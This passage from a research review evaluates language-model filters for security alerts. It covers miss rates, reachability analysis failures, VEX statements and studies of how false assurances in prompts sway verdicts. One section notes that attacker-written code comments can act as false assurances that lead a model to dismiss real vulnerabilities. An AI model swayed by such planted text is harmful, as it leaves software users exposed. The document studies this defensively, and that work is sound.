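GPT-5 in Aider had the highest F1 in the study but dismissed more than half of the real vulnerabilities. DeepSeek Chat in OpenHands had the lowest F1 and was the only combination that dismissed none. The false-alarm removal rate is no better a guide to safety. Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands and DeepSeek Chat with a single prompt both removed 21 of 31 false alarms, but one dismissed 2 vulnerabilities and the other 11.

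GPT-5 in OpenHands dismissed 40 alerts, 12 of which were real vulnerabilities. At 25 dollars a review, dismissing them would save 1,000 dollars, which is worthwhile only if a missed vulnerability costs less than about 83 dollars on average.

These samples are small, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 87% where 12 of 18 were missed, and as high as 15% where none of 19 were. The labels are also uncertain. Only two of the 19 real alerts matched a vulnerability that the project had patched, and Xiong judged the other 48 alerts, consulting experts when unsure. Some of GPT-5's misses may therefore be disagreements about what counts as a vulnerability, but this is unlikely to explain most of them, because Claude Sonnet 4 in the same framework agreed with 17 of the 19 real labels.

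### Easier alerts and access to other files

In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent did much better on a set of C and C++ alerts. To rule out memorised answers, Xiong and Zhang collected these 50 CodeQL alerts from versions of five projects that appeared 10 to 12 months after the model's training ended. Two people labelled the alerts independently and found 28 real and 22 false. Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent dismissed only 1 of the 28 real alerts (4%) and removed 21 of the 22 false alarms. On the Java alerts, it had dismissed 5 of 19 real alerts and removed 18 of 28 false alarms.

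The model and framework were identical, so the improvement must come from the alerts or their labels. At least 12 of the 22 C and C++ false alarms came from a rule that reports unused variables. The agent only has to search for a later use of the variable to settle one of these alerts. In the media player mpv, for example, it found that a variable declared on line 272 was used on line 336. Deciding whether an attacker's input can reach a dangerous operation is much harder. Nobody ran GPT-5 on this set, so the result is no evidence that GPT-5's Java misses were a fluke.

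Xiong and Zhang also changed what the agent could do:

| Claude Sonnet 4 on the C and C++ alerts | Real alerts dismissed (of 28) | False alarms removed (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 1 | 21 |
| Agent without access to other files | 0 | 10 |
| Agent without tools for checking calculations | 3 | 20 |
| Single prompt | 1 | 8 |
| Single prompt with every file the agent had read | 1 | 8 |
| Single prompt in the style of LLM4SA | 9 | 17 |

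When the agent could not access other files, it gave no verdict on 26 alerts that it had previously judged correctly. This made it less useful but no more dangerous, as long as undecided alerts go to a person. Giving the model all the right files at once did not help, so most of the gain came from letting the agent look things up step by step.

The tools for checking calculations mattered mainly for alerts about multiplying integers, where the agent has to work out how large a value each type can hold. The overlooked audio driver bug depended on the same kind of detail. The LLM4SA-style prompt removed twice as many false alarms as the ordinary single prompt but dismissed nine times as many real alerts, so counting only false alarms would make it look like an improvement.

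### Reliable on injection, unreliable on cryptography

The OWASP Benchmark is a collection of small Java web programs, some with a deliberate weakness and some that only appear to have one. Xiong and Zhang ran Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent on it. The agent removed about 94% of the false alarms and dismissed 314 of 1,411 real weaknesses, or 22%. The average conceals large differences between types:

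| Weakness | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1% |
| Command injection | 2% |
| Cookie without the "secure" setting | 50% |
| Weak cryptography | 77% |
| Mixing trusted and untrusted data | 77% |
| Weak hashing | 85% |

The last four types make up just over a quarter of the real weaknesses but account for about 92% of the misses. In an injection attack, text supplied by the attacker becomes part of a command or query, and an agent can trace that text through the program. A weak hash function gives the agent no such text to trace, so it has to know that the algorithm is no longer acceptable and decide that this matters in the program it is checking. Xiong and Zhang suggest that the agent may treat such alerts as advice about good practice, or assume protections that do not exist.

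The agent also had trouble with false alarms about cryptography, often because it found another problem nearby. The programs print error details to the user when encryption fails, and the agent counted this as confirming the alert, even though the analyser had reported a different weakness.

Telling the model what counts as a weakness may prevent many of these misses. ZeroFalse, a system by Iranmanesh and colleagues, does this with rules for each type of weakness. It was also tested on the OWASP Benchmark, and the precision and recall reported for Grok 4 imply that the model dismissed only about 10 of 1,449 real weaknesses. The 1,449 included 293 cases of weak cryptography, and at a miss rate of 77%, Grok 4 would have dismissed about 226 of those alone. The rules can't explain the whole difference, because the model was different and ZeroFalse also showed it the data's path through the code.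 With the same additions, DeepSeek-R1's F1 on the benchmark fell from 0.895 to 0.791.

### From benchmark programs to real code

One OWASP program puts the word "safe", the visitor's input and the word "moresafe" into a list. It deletes the first item and uses the second of the two that remain, which is always "moresafe". CodeQL doesn't track positions in the list, so it warns that the visitor's input could reach a database query. A model can work out from a few neighbouring lines that the warning is false. Iranmanesh and colleagues note that benchmark programs also tend to contain comments and descriptive variable names that make them unlike production code.

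Benchmark results can overstate how many false alarms a model will remove from real projects, or understate how many real vulnerabilities it will miss. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed more than 85% of the OWASP false alarms but only 8 of the 35 (23%) from real projects, where it dismissed no real vulnerabilities. The gpt-oss-20b model removed more than 90% of false alarms in both settings, but its miss rate rose from about 5% on the benchmark to 22% on real code.

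Memorised labels are probably not the main reason. When Xiong and Zhang gave three models only the name of an OWASP program and asked whether it was vulnerable, all three were right about half the time.

On ZeroFalse's real code, GPT-5 removed 32 of the 35 false alarms and Grok 4 removed 30, and neither dismissed any of the 23 real vulnerabilities. In Xiong and Zhang's study, however, GPT-5 dismissed 12 of 18 real Java alerts. These results seem hard to reconcile, since both studies used CodeQL and open-source Java projects. Part of the explanation may be that ZeroFalse gave the model the relevant route and rules, while Xiong and Zhang only asked it to verify the alert.

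The two studies also used different alerts. ZeroFalse's 23 real alerts came from five projects, each chosen for one published vulnerability, and 11 came from a single project, so they are closer to five independent tests than to 23. The vulnerabilities became public between 2014 and 2023, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. Iranmanesh and colleagues labelled each alert by comparing it with the fix for the published vulnerability. If an alert pointed to a different bug that the fix did not touch, it counted as a false alarm, and a model that dismissed it was scored as correct. Xiong and Zhang's random sample is closer to what a reviewer would ordinarily see.

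*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) identifies similar weaknesses in other evaluations. In one evaluation, two experts confirmed that 43 sampled alerts were false and could not label another 7, so the sample contained no confirmed bug for the filter to miss. In another, about 85% of the alerts were real, so a filter could score well by keeping nearly everything. Weak evaluations predate language models. *Trusting the Tool* notes that earlier alert classifiers benefited from leaks between their training and test data.

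### Instructions that help one model and harm another

BugLens replaces the question "is this a bug?" with two stages. The model first considers whether harm could follow if an attacker could set the suspect value to anything and every check failed. If so, the model then works out which checks apply along the value's route through the code and whether they prevent the harm. In April 2025, Li, Zhang and colleagues compared this procedure with the single question on 120 alerts about Linux sound drivers, 22 of which were real bugs, in *Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-Style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel*.

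| Model | Simple question: real bugs dismissed (of 22) | Simple question: false alarms removed (of 98) | BugLens: real bugs dismissed (of 22) | BugLens: false alarms removed (of 98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 18 | 91 | 0 | 95 |
| o1 | 18 | 92 | 3 | 92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 75 | 1 | 89 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5 | 56 | 4 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 74 | 12 | 95 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 | 47 | 13 | 96 |

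The procedure turned o3-mini from one of the two worst filters in the table, along with o1, into the best. It also turned Claude 3.7 Sonnet from a cautious filter into one that dismissed more than half of the bugs. An operator therefore can't assume that a prompt that works well with one model is safe with another.

Nearly all the misses came from the second stage, in which the model assesses the checks. After the first stage alone, four of the six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had dismissed none of the 22 bugs, though with so few bugs the miss rate could still be as high as 13%. Claude had by then removed 67 of the 98 false alarms (68%), similar to the 64% that EVIDENT removed with GPT-5.5 on different alerts. A filter that used only the first stage would leave more alerts for people to read, but the idea deserves a larger test. The model would assess only whether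 the suspect operation matters, and people would judge whether the code's defences work.

On a wider set of 251 driver alerts, BugLens with o3-mini removed 218 of 227 false alarms and dismissed none of the 24 real bugs. Earlier human reviewers had wrongly dismissed 4 of the 24 (17%). Li and colleagues found those 4 by re-examining alerts that BugLens had kept, so any bug that both BugLens and the reviewers dismissed would still be counted as a false alarm.

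The researchers also designed part of the procedure in response to observed misses, and chose o3-mini because it did best on the task. Both choices make zero misses more likely than on new alerts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* reports the closest thing to a rerun, a driver test in which BugLens dismissed between 4 and 17 of 40 bugs, depending on which of four newer models it used.

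### Attack alerts judged one at a time

Models vary similarly on intrusion alerts. In *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026) built a small network of virtual machines, attacked it with standard tools, and selected 104 alerts from the attacks and 74 from harmless activity. They gave each model a two-sentence prompt and one alert at a time.

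| Model | Real threats dismissed (of 104) | False alarms removed (of 74) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5 (5%) | 20 (27%) |
| GPT-4o | 6 (6%) | 22 (30%) |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 7 (7%) | 49 (66%) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18 (17%) | 34 (46%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 31 (30%) | 52 (70%) |

GPT-4.1 removed more than twice as many false alarms as the older GPT-4o, but it missed five times as many threats. Much of the difference seems to be that GPT-4.1 dismisses alerts more readily. GPT-4.5 Preview was better at telling threats from false alarms, since it removed nearly as many false alarms as GPT-4.1 and missed far fewer threats.

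A linear support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that needs much less computation, achieved the highest F1 score. It was trained on labelled alerts from the same laboratory, where most attacks came from one toolkit, so it may have learned to recognise that toolkit. The language models received no examples and no information about what happened before or after an alert, so Rieger and colleagues describe the results as a lower bound on what such models can do.

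### A test that could settle the question

Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025. Some of the stronger models now available may dismiss far fewer real bugs, but the BugLens rerun is a reason not to assume they do. A low miss rate for one current model would not show that the others also have low miss rates.

Whether a miss rate is low enough also depends on how common real bugs are. If only 1 alert in 1,000 were real and the error rates stayed the same, LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 would save money overall as long as each missed bug cost less than about $190,000. The limit for GPT-5 in OpenHands would be about $35,000, so neither would be acceptable for bugs that cost $1 million.

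A decisive test would need many more real bugs, with labels that do not depend on a reviewer's opinion. Bugs found by fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs until something goes wrong, would have such labels, because an input that crashes the program proves the bug exists. Researchers could collect several hundred such bugs that became public after the models were trained, keep those for which a static analyser had raised an alert, and count how many each filter dismissed. The set would include bugs that people tend to overlook.

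The removal rate could come from a separate sample of a company's ordinary alerts, including those with missing code, so nobody would have to label thousands of false alarms.

To support a 1% limit on the miss rate, a test would need the 299 independent bugs calculated earlier if the filter missed none, or about 473 if it missed one. A filter with a true miss rate of 12% would dismiss about 36 of 300 bugs, so a test of this size would easily distinguish it from a filter within the 1% limit. The researchers would have to choose the final prompts before the test and run the same alerts through a simple prompt, an agent, BugLens and EVIDENT, using current models.

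Fuzzing rarely finds weak cryptography or missing permission checks, so those flaws would need their own collections of test bugs and their own miss rates. The bugs could perhaps come from confirmed security reports. The collections would also have to be replaced regularly, because later models may train on the published bugs and their fixes.

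## Whether unreachable code is a safe reason to dismiss a vulnerability

A dependency scanner starts from a software bill of materials, a list of the outside libraries in a program and their versions. It looks up each library in a public database that records every known vulnerability with its CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number and the range of versions affected. If the database lists all versions below 1.0.8 as vulnerable and the program contains 1.0.7, the scanner raises an alert.

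This matching doesn't take into account how the program uses the library. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2026) made sure their lists of libraries were accurate, then checked by hand the 113 alerts that two popular scanners raised for 16 open-source projects. They confirmed only 9. One Ruby project got ten alerts about a large general-purpose library, nearly all concerning attacks over the web. The project used a small part of the library and never loaded the parts that contained those flaws.

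Reachability analysis tries to remove such alerts with a call graph, a map of which functions in a program call which others. The analyser begins at the program's entry points, where execution can start, and follows the calls from there. If it never reaches the vulnerable function, the filter dismisses the alert. *CAPE* (2026), which describes a system for ranking vulnerabilities, takes such a result to mean the component is not exploitable. This inference holds only if the graph includes every call the program can make.

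### How one missing call hides a danger

Suppose a website lets visitors upload photos and export an album. A visitor picks a format, and the program uses reflection to call the matching export function. The PDF export calls render_pdf, a library function with a known flaw that lets an attacker take over the server with a malicious photo caption.

| Function | What it calls | In the call graph? |
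|---|---|---|
| main | upload_photo | Yes |
| main | export_album | Yes |
| upload_photo | resize_image, in an image library | Yes |
| export_album | export_pdf, by a name put together while the program runs | No |
| export_pdf | render_pdf, in the PDF library | Yes |

The analyser starts at main and reaches only upload_photo, export_album and resize_image. The call graph shows export_pdf calling render_pdf, but nothing calling export_pdf, so the filter dismisses the alert about render_pdf. However, a visitor who writes a malicious caption and asks for a PDF will still run render_pdf.

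If render_pdf calls 30 other functions that nothing else uses, the gap will also cause the filter to dismiss any vulnerability in them. Any soundy analyser that leaves out reflection can make these mistakes.

### Present, reachable, executed, exploitable

When people say a program "doesn't use" a vulnerable function, they can mean at least four things. Each relies on different evidence and can be wrong for different reasons.

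| Claim about the vulnerable code | Usual evidence | How a "no" can be wrong | Why a "yes" may still be a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program contains it | List of libraries, or the compiled program | Someone copied the code in under another name | The code may never run |
| The program can reach it | A path in the call graph | The graph lacks a call | The path may need conditions that never hold |
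| The program has executed it | A test or a live run | No run used the right input | An attacker may not control the input |
| An attacker can exploit it | A working attack, or an argument about inputs and settings | Someone overlooks an input or misreads a setting | The attack may work only in the test environment |

It is easy to forget that the first claim can be wrong, because the list of libraries looks definite. *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (2026) cites research on vulnerabilities in components that developers had cloned or renamed. Tools that rely on a project's declared dependencies can miss these vulnerabilities.

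If vulnerable code really is absent or unreachable, nobody can exploit it through the program. Code that merely hasn't run so far may still be exploitable. Even when vulnerable code is reachable, it is often harmless. *SCARVA* (Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two cases. Version 1.4.7 of the web server nginx came with a version of the encryption library OpenSSL that contains Heartbleed, a missing length check that let anyone able to connect over HTTPS read parts of the server's memory. The database MongoDB 8.2.6 includes a flawed version of the compression library Brotli and can potentially reach the flaw, but its default settings compress network messages by three other methods, so an attacker has no route to it. A correct call graph would keep both alerts, because telling them apart requires knowing MongoDB's compression settings.

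### What call graphs miss when programs run

A function that runs is reachable even if the call graph omits it, so researchers can test a call graph by running the program and looking for executed functions that are missing from the graph. Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024) did this with 13 analysis tools and 1,000 Android apps in *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*. On the 126 apps that every tool could process, the tools missed an average of 61% of the methods (functions belonging to a class) that ran. The apps received only five minutes of random input, and longer runs could only have increased the number of missed methods.

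Many of the misses come from calls that don't appear in the app's code. For example, when an app asks Android to run a background task, Android calls a method named doInBackground. The app itself never calls that method, so an analyser must be built to account for this behaviour. About one in six of the methods that ran had no caller inside the app. An analyser that doesn't treat such a method as an entry point may also miss hundreds of others that can be reached only through it.

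More precise call graphs missed more of the methods that apps executed. A crude algorithm links a call to every method that the declared types allow, while a precise one works out which objects can occur and drops the other links. In the tool FlowDroid, the crudest of four algorithms missed an average of 1,294 executed methods per app and the most precise missed 1,965. This is a problem for a filter, because precision removes false alarms. Samhi and colleagues could not tell whether the precise algorithms or their implementations caused the extra misses.

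The 61% counts methods of every kind, most of which have no known flaw, so it is not a miss rate for vulnerabilities. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) come closer to the question in *When Static Reachability Says No* by starting from the verdicts a filter would act on. They used the analyser Joern to build call graphs for two Python programs, asciinema (which records terminal sessions) and Sublist3r (which queries search engines), and then ran the programs.

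| | Functions judged unreachable | Of these, functions that ran |
|---|---|---|
| asciinema | 123 | 113 |
| Sublist3r | 24 | 19 |

Another tool had raised six security alerts about these programs. Five were in functions judged unreachable, and all five functions ran.

These two programs are not a fair sample. The researchers picked them from a collection of five partly because Joern's graph differed from one that other researchers had made by hand, and they aimed some of their test runs at known alerts. But asciinema's own test script, which was not written for this study, already ran 86 of the 123 functions.

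Four missing calls accounted for 50 of the 113 errors in asciinema. When a user types a command, the program stores the matching class in a variable and later creates an object from that variable. Joern recorded no call for the object's creation, so the code for recording and playback appeared unreachable. Such errors come in large groups, so a filter could be right about hundreds of programs and then wrong about nearly everything in the next one.

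The handmade graph was no better as a check. Of the functions Joern marked as unreachable, 66 were also unreachable in the handmade graph, but 57 of those 66 ran. The graph's makers may have defined calls in a way that excludes certain implicit ones, which could explain some of the omissions. Even so, a test against this graph would have counted those 57 errors as correct.

Earlier measurements of how much reachability analysis misses vary widely. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite a study of 31 Java programs in which call graphs contained a median of 88% of what ran. They also cite a reachability tool for JavaScript packages that missed 48% of the cases in a manual baseline.

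### A 74% reduction with no count of misses

Reachability analysis also requires a list of the vulnerable functions. Most advisories identify them in ordinary prose, if at all, but the vulnerability database for the programming language Go lists them in machine-readable form. Zhou and colleagues used it to filter the alerts for 12 well-known Go projects, which reduced the number of alerts from 121 to 31. For the monitoring system Prometheus, it fell from 10 to 1.

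Their tool searched each compiled program's symbol table, an index of the functions inside, for the names of the vulnerable ones instead of tracing calls. This tests whether the code is present. It has one advantage over a call graph, since a function that the compiler left out cannot run. However, compilers sometimes copy a short function's code into the functions that call it, and its name can then disappear from the table while the code stays in the program.

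The study counts all 90 removed reports as false alarms, but nobody checked them for missed vulnerabilities. The 74.4% reduction is therefore the share of all alerts that the method removed. The miss rate is unknown, though it could be very low given how the method works.

For the 16 projects in other languages, a check for use of the vulnerable functions cut the 113 alerts to 42 and kept all 9 confirmed ones. The researchers had confirmed vulnerabilities partly by searching the code for uses of the same functions, so they could also have missed calls hidden from the filter, which would make the measured miss rate of zero too low. Even if the labels are correct, keeping all 9 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 28%.

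### Showing that code can run

A tool can try to show that code is reachable by running it. *FIKA* (Gamage, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) does this for Java programs. It builds a call graph, lists every place where the project calls a library, and runs the project's existing tests to see which of these call sites they cover. For each call site the tests miss, it gives a language model the source code and the shortest chain of calls leading there from a public method. It then asks the model for a short program that does the necessary setup and makes the first call in the chain.

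FIKA then compiles and runs the result and checks whether execution reached the call site, so it doesn't rely on the model's claim that it did. If execution didn't reach the call site, FIKA tells the model where it left the intended path, and the model tries again, up to five times. The tool rejects any program that replaces part of the project with a stand-in, because the model could otherwise reach the call site through code that the real project doesn't contain.

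In eight projects, the existing tests covered 1,754 of 3,219 call sites. FIKA reached another 609, or 42% of the remainder. One generated program gave the PDF library PDFBox a malformed file and, through a long chain of calls, triggered an error message that no test had triggered. In a separate trial on reported vulnerabilities, FIKA executed 43 of 44 targets, compared with 36 for the fuzzer Jazzer in the same time. The 43 may include calls that don't reach vulnerable code, because for most of the vulnerabilities that FIKA could trace to a call, no rule identified the vulnerable function, so any call into the affected library counted.

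A successful run shows that the code can execute, but not that an attacker could make it execute, because the generated program can call any public method with any arguments.

FIKA's failure to reach a call is very weak evidence that the call can't be reached. In the web framework Jooby, FIKA could not reach one call that happens only when an internal cache is empty and the program's environment is set up in a particular way. The model did not manage to construct that state, but an ordinary server may well be in it every time it starts. The 856 call sites that FIKA never reached are a mixture, in unknown proportions, of code that cannot run and code that runs only under conditions that are hard to set up. Dismissing them all would mean treating the limits of one language model, DeepSeek V3.2, as facts about the program. FIKA is useful for deciding which alerts to review sooner, but it gives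 no grounds for removing any.

### Recording a dismissal in public

When a software company decides that a vulnerable library doesn't endanger its product, its customers' scanners go on raising the same alert. The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, or VEX, is a standard format in which the company can publish its decision. A VEX statement can declare the product "not affected" and give a justification that software can read. Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-BENCH*, use four justifications adapted from the standard, with real cases:

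| Justification | Example |
|---|---|
| Code not present | Apache Dubbo does not include the affected module, although advisories mention the broader library |
| Code not reachable | Nacos includes the library but never refers to the functions that the fix changed |
| Requires configuration | Apache Airflow has a setting that turns the affected feature off by default |
| Requires environment | The attack on Presto needs a runtime environment that the project doesn't support |

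Producers use VEX to communicate a verdict, but as Zhou and colleagues point out, VEX does not verify it. The producer does the checking instead of the customers, and if the producer is wrong, every customer who relies on the statement loses the alert. The public justification gives some protection against this because, unlike a bare "not affected", it includes a specific claim that outsiders can test. An outsider who finds a call to the supposedly unreachable function can show that the claim is false.

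Which justification a company gives matters because each fails under different circumstances. The justification for Airflow would stop applying if somebody changed the setting, and the one for Nacos would stop applying if a programmer added a call to the vulnerable code.

### How agents and scanners did on expert-labelled cases

Shi and colleagues also tested whether language models can make these decisions. They collected 75 cases from 35 popular projects in Go, Python and Java, each pairing a project with a known vulnerability in a library. Security experts spent about half an hour on each case and judged 22 of the 75 (29.3%) truly affected. The models worked as agents that could search the project's files and look up the vulnerability on the web. These are averages over three runs, converted from the published rates:

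| Model | Affected cases missed (of 22) | Unaffected cases dismissed (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.7 (12%) | 47 (89%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 (27%) | 51 (96%) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.3 (47%) | 50 (94%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 (59%) | 46 (86%) |

GPT-5.5 had the best accuracy, 89.3%, but its recall was 72.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 had slightly lower accuracy, 88.4%, but higher recall, 87.9%. A reviewer using Opus would read about 7 more alerts than one using GPT-5.5 and find about 3 more real dangers. At half an hour per alert and 75 dollars an hour, each additional danger found would cost roughly 80 dollars. But about 1 in 19 of the alerts that Opus dismissed was real, far above the cost rule's limit of 1 in 40,000 for a million-dollar miss.

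With only 22 affected cases, the figures are rough. GPT-5.5's true miss rate could be anywhere from 11% to 50%, and Opus's from about 3% to 35%, so the test doesn't firmly establish that Opus misses less. The labels also come from people reading code. Reviewers confirmed 88.3% of the first labels and settled the rest by discussion.

The conventional tools did worse, though on even fewer cases. Shi and colleagues could test reachability analysis only on the 30 Go cases, and the published rates imply that just 7 of those were affected. Google's OSV-Scanner, matching versions alone, raised alerts for 29 of the 30 and caught all 7. With reachability analysis turned on, it dropped 7 of its 22 false alarms and 1 real danger. That one miss cut its recall from 100% to 85.7%. It shows that reachability analysis can dismiss a real danger, but with only 7 affected cases, the true miss rate could be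 anything from under 1% to 58%.

The other reachability tool, govulncheck, has to build the project first, and it completed only 19 of the 30 cases. Its recall was 28.6% (2 of 7), but the published figures are consistent with 4 of its 5 misses being cases it never finished and only 1 being a wrong verdict. An analysis that fails to run finds no path to the vulnerable function, and a careless script can easily record that as "not affected".

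Models make a similar mistake. Barsch and colleagues tested newer models on 54 C and C++ cases, 18 of them exploitable. On their own, the models caught between 35% (Gemma 4) and 74% (GPT-5.6 Luna) of the exploitable cases, even though a verdict of "potentially affected" counted as a catch. Claude Opus 5.5 caught 54%, but this doesn't show that it is worse than the older Opus tested on VEX-BENCH, because the two sets of cases differ too much.

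In 37 of 96 assessments that the researchers read closely, the model had treated a lack of evidence as evidence. In 9 of the 32 assessments that concerned an exploitable case, it examined a newer version of the code where the flaw was already fixed, and concluded that the program was safe. Other models reviewed those nine assessments and accepted the verdict in all 28 of their reports. But SCARVA keeps an independent record of every command the model ran and every file it opened, so a person who checks the record can see that the model examined the wrong version.

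### What would make the claim strong enough to act on

The most convincing reason to dismiss a vulnerability is that the product doesn't contain the vulnerable code. If the photo website can do without PDF export, its developers can delete the feature and the library. Anyone can then check that the code is gone, as long as they search the finished product for the code itself as well as the library's name.

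If the code has to stay, the analysis should take its list of vulnerable functions from the fix, for the exact version in the product, and start from every entry point, including those that only a framework calls. It also needs a rule for calls whose targets it cannot determine. The safest rule is to dismiss an alert only if no reachable function makes such a call. On the photo website, the alert about render_pdf would then remain because of the call in export_album.

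Such a rule has to check the whole reachable part of the program. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried a less demanding rule that mostly checks the code around the target and changes "unreachable" to "unknown" when something there looks suspicious. It corrected 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema but none of the five on security alerts, because the missing calls were several steps above those functions, where the rule did not check. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a system for finding and triaging vulnerabilities, combines the call graphs of several analysers and grades direct calls as strong and inferred ones as weak. These grades help a reader judge a path that the analysers found, but the system cannot grade a call that they all missed.

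For those, the only independent check described here is to run the code. Operators can record which functions run during tests and, if the slowdown is acceptable, in the live product, then compare them with the graph. If a function runs that the graph shows as unreachable, the graph is missing a call. A single gap can hide dozens of functions, so it would be sensible to suspend every dismissal that relies on the graph until somebody finds the cause. Finding no such function is weaker evidence, because the dangerous input may be one that nobody has sent yet.

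Developers can also enforce the claim that the code is unreachable by replacing render_pdf with a version that refuses to run and reports the attempt. If the function is unreachable, users will notice no difference. If something does call it, the visitor will see an error message, but an attacker won't be able to use the function to take over the server, and the developers will learn that their call graph was wrong. But when a fixed version of the library is available and installs without trouble, updating is usually less work than any of this.

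## Why models accept false assurances and what makes them more careful

A language model that filters alerts often receives other information along with the alert and the code, such as notes from other tools that an earlier line checks a pointer or that nothing calls the function. Some of these assurances are false, for example because a call graph is missing a call. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao measured how such notes change a model's verdict and tried several ways of making the same model more careful.

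### One function, six kinds of notes

Liu and Gao used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a public collection that pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version. A model that understands the code should call the first vulnerable and the second safe. The researchers built an analyser that lists the risky operations in a function, such as array accesses and divisions. For each operation, it notes which checks protect it and what the function fails to guarantee. Eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI then carried out 16,572 audits with different notes:

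| Notes | What the model read |
|---|---|
| None | Only the function |
| All true notes | Everything the analyser reported |
| Relevant true notes | Notes about the operations that the repair affects |
| Irrelevant true notes | Notes about other operations |
| False assurances | The vulnerable function, with a claim that the missing check is there |
| False warnings | The repaired function, with a claim that a check is missing |

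One vulnerable function used a number as a position in an array without rejecting negative values. The false assurance was that line 12 made this check, but line 12 only returned an error code. A careful reader could disprove such assurances from the function alone.

Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only 2 points, with a 95% interval from −3 to +7. False assurances made the model deepseek-chat miss more vulnerable functions. It found 75% of them with true notes and 64% with false assurances about the same operations. Four of the seven models tested later lost between 13 and 19 points.

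False warnings did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and they sometimes raised it. For example, deepseek-chat correctly called 79% of repaired functions safe when given false warnings, up from 67% with true notes.

### Measuring which way a note pulls

Accuracy alone can hide how much a model trusts its notes. If a model already calls nearly every function vulnerable, a false warning can't push it much further. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moves verdicts towards its own claim:

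assurance shift = share of vulnerable functions called safe with false assurances − share called safe with true notes

warning shift = share of repaired functions called vulnerable with false warnings − share called vulnerable with true notes

asymmetry = assurance shift − warning shift

Suppose a model calls 25 of 100 vulnerable functions safe when the notes are true and 36 when they contain false assurances. Its assurance shift is +0.11. Suppose it also calls 33 of 100 repaired functions vulnerable when the notes are true and 21 when they contain false warnings. Its warning shift is −0.12, because the false warnings made it call fewer functions vulnerable. The asymmetry is the assurance shift minus the warning shift, or 0.23. These figures are close to deepseek-chat's. A model swayed equally by false assurances and false warnings would have an asymmetry of zero.

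The researchers devised this measure after seeing results from the first four configurations, so those results could not test it. They then wrote down their hypothesis and planned analysis before running seven new models. The average asymmetry was +0.16, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.24, and it was positive for six of the seven. The exception, kimi-k2.6, called most functions vulnerable whatever the notes claimed. No outside party recorded the date of the plan, so readers have to trust the researchers that it came first.

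### Failing to look

When a note contains a false warning that a check is missing, the model tends to go to that line, find the check and reject the warning. It more often repeats a false assurance that a check is present and moves on. By a conservative count, deepseek-chat disputed false warnings in 80% of its answers and false assurances in 28%.

Deepseek-chat could usually have spotted the false assurances. Liu and Gao gave it the same notes in a separate call and asked it only to compare each one with the code. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false warnings, and wrongly rejected only 2% of the true assurances. The model therefore seems to accept false assurances mostly because it doesn't check them, though establishing that something is absent may also be harder than finding something present. Across 57 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, it refuted every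 false note for 48 of the repaired functions but only 36 of the vulnerable ones.

This explanation doesn't fit every model equally well. Alibaba's qwen-plus disputed false assurances more often than false warnings. False assurances did not mislead it at first, but they lowered its detection by 11 points on a later set of functions.

### Why false assurances are worse for a filter

A filter that accepts a false assurance may dismiss a real danger, whereas accepting a false warning only leads to an unnecessary review. Models check warnings, including the alert itself, fairly readily. The greater risk comes from information accompanying the alert, such as a claim that a value stays within bounds or that the vulnerable code is unreachable. Text written by an attacker, such as a code comment, can also act as a false assurance.

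Vaguer reassurance can also make models miss vulnerabilities. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 435 PrimeVul pairs and other vulnerable code, adding single sentences to the prompts. On the PrimeVul functions, a statement that an automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE" lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection by about 12 points. A milder statement, that the code had passed its security checks, lowered it by about 2 points.

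Across all the sentences tested, detection and false alarms rose or fell together by almost the same amount. The sentences made models more or less willing to call code vulnerable, but no better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. This seems to conflict with the asymmetry, but the two kinds of claim differ. A model can look for a check on line 12, whereas "marked SAFE" gives it nothing specific to look for.

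When Shahriar and colleagues told the models that correctly identifying safe code keeps development running smoothly and prevents delays from false alarms, detection fell by an average of 25 points on the PrimeVul functions. An operator might easily include such a sentence in a filter's prompt, since the purpose of a filter is to spare people false alarms, but it would be safer to leave it out.

Describing the harm from a missed vulnerability barely changed detection, which on average stayed within a quarter of a point of its level under the neutral prompt. The cautious prompt that reduced Codex's misses went further and told the agent to keep an alert when uncertain.

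### Changing how the notes appear

Liu and Gao first tried to reduce the harm by changing the prompt. Telling deepseek-chat to quote the relevant code before relying on a note raised detection under false assurances by 11 points, but given the number of methods they tried, that gain could have been chance. Printing the cited line next to each note made no difference, even though the line plainly contradicted the claim. Removing all assurances did not restore the lost detection either, and it lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true.

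Rewording each assurance as a claim "to verify" worked best of the four methods, raising detection from 64% to 82%. But the researchers had picked it for its results on those same functions. On 192 new pairs, detection rose only from 38% to 45%. The model found 10 functions it had missed with the original wording and missed 5 it had found, a difference that could easily be chance. Part of the method's earlier lead was probably luck, as can happen with any prompt picked from several.

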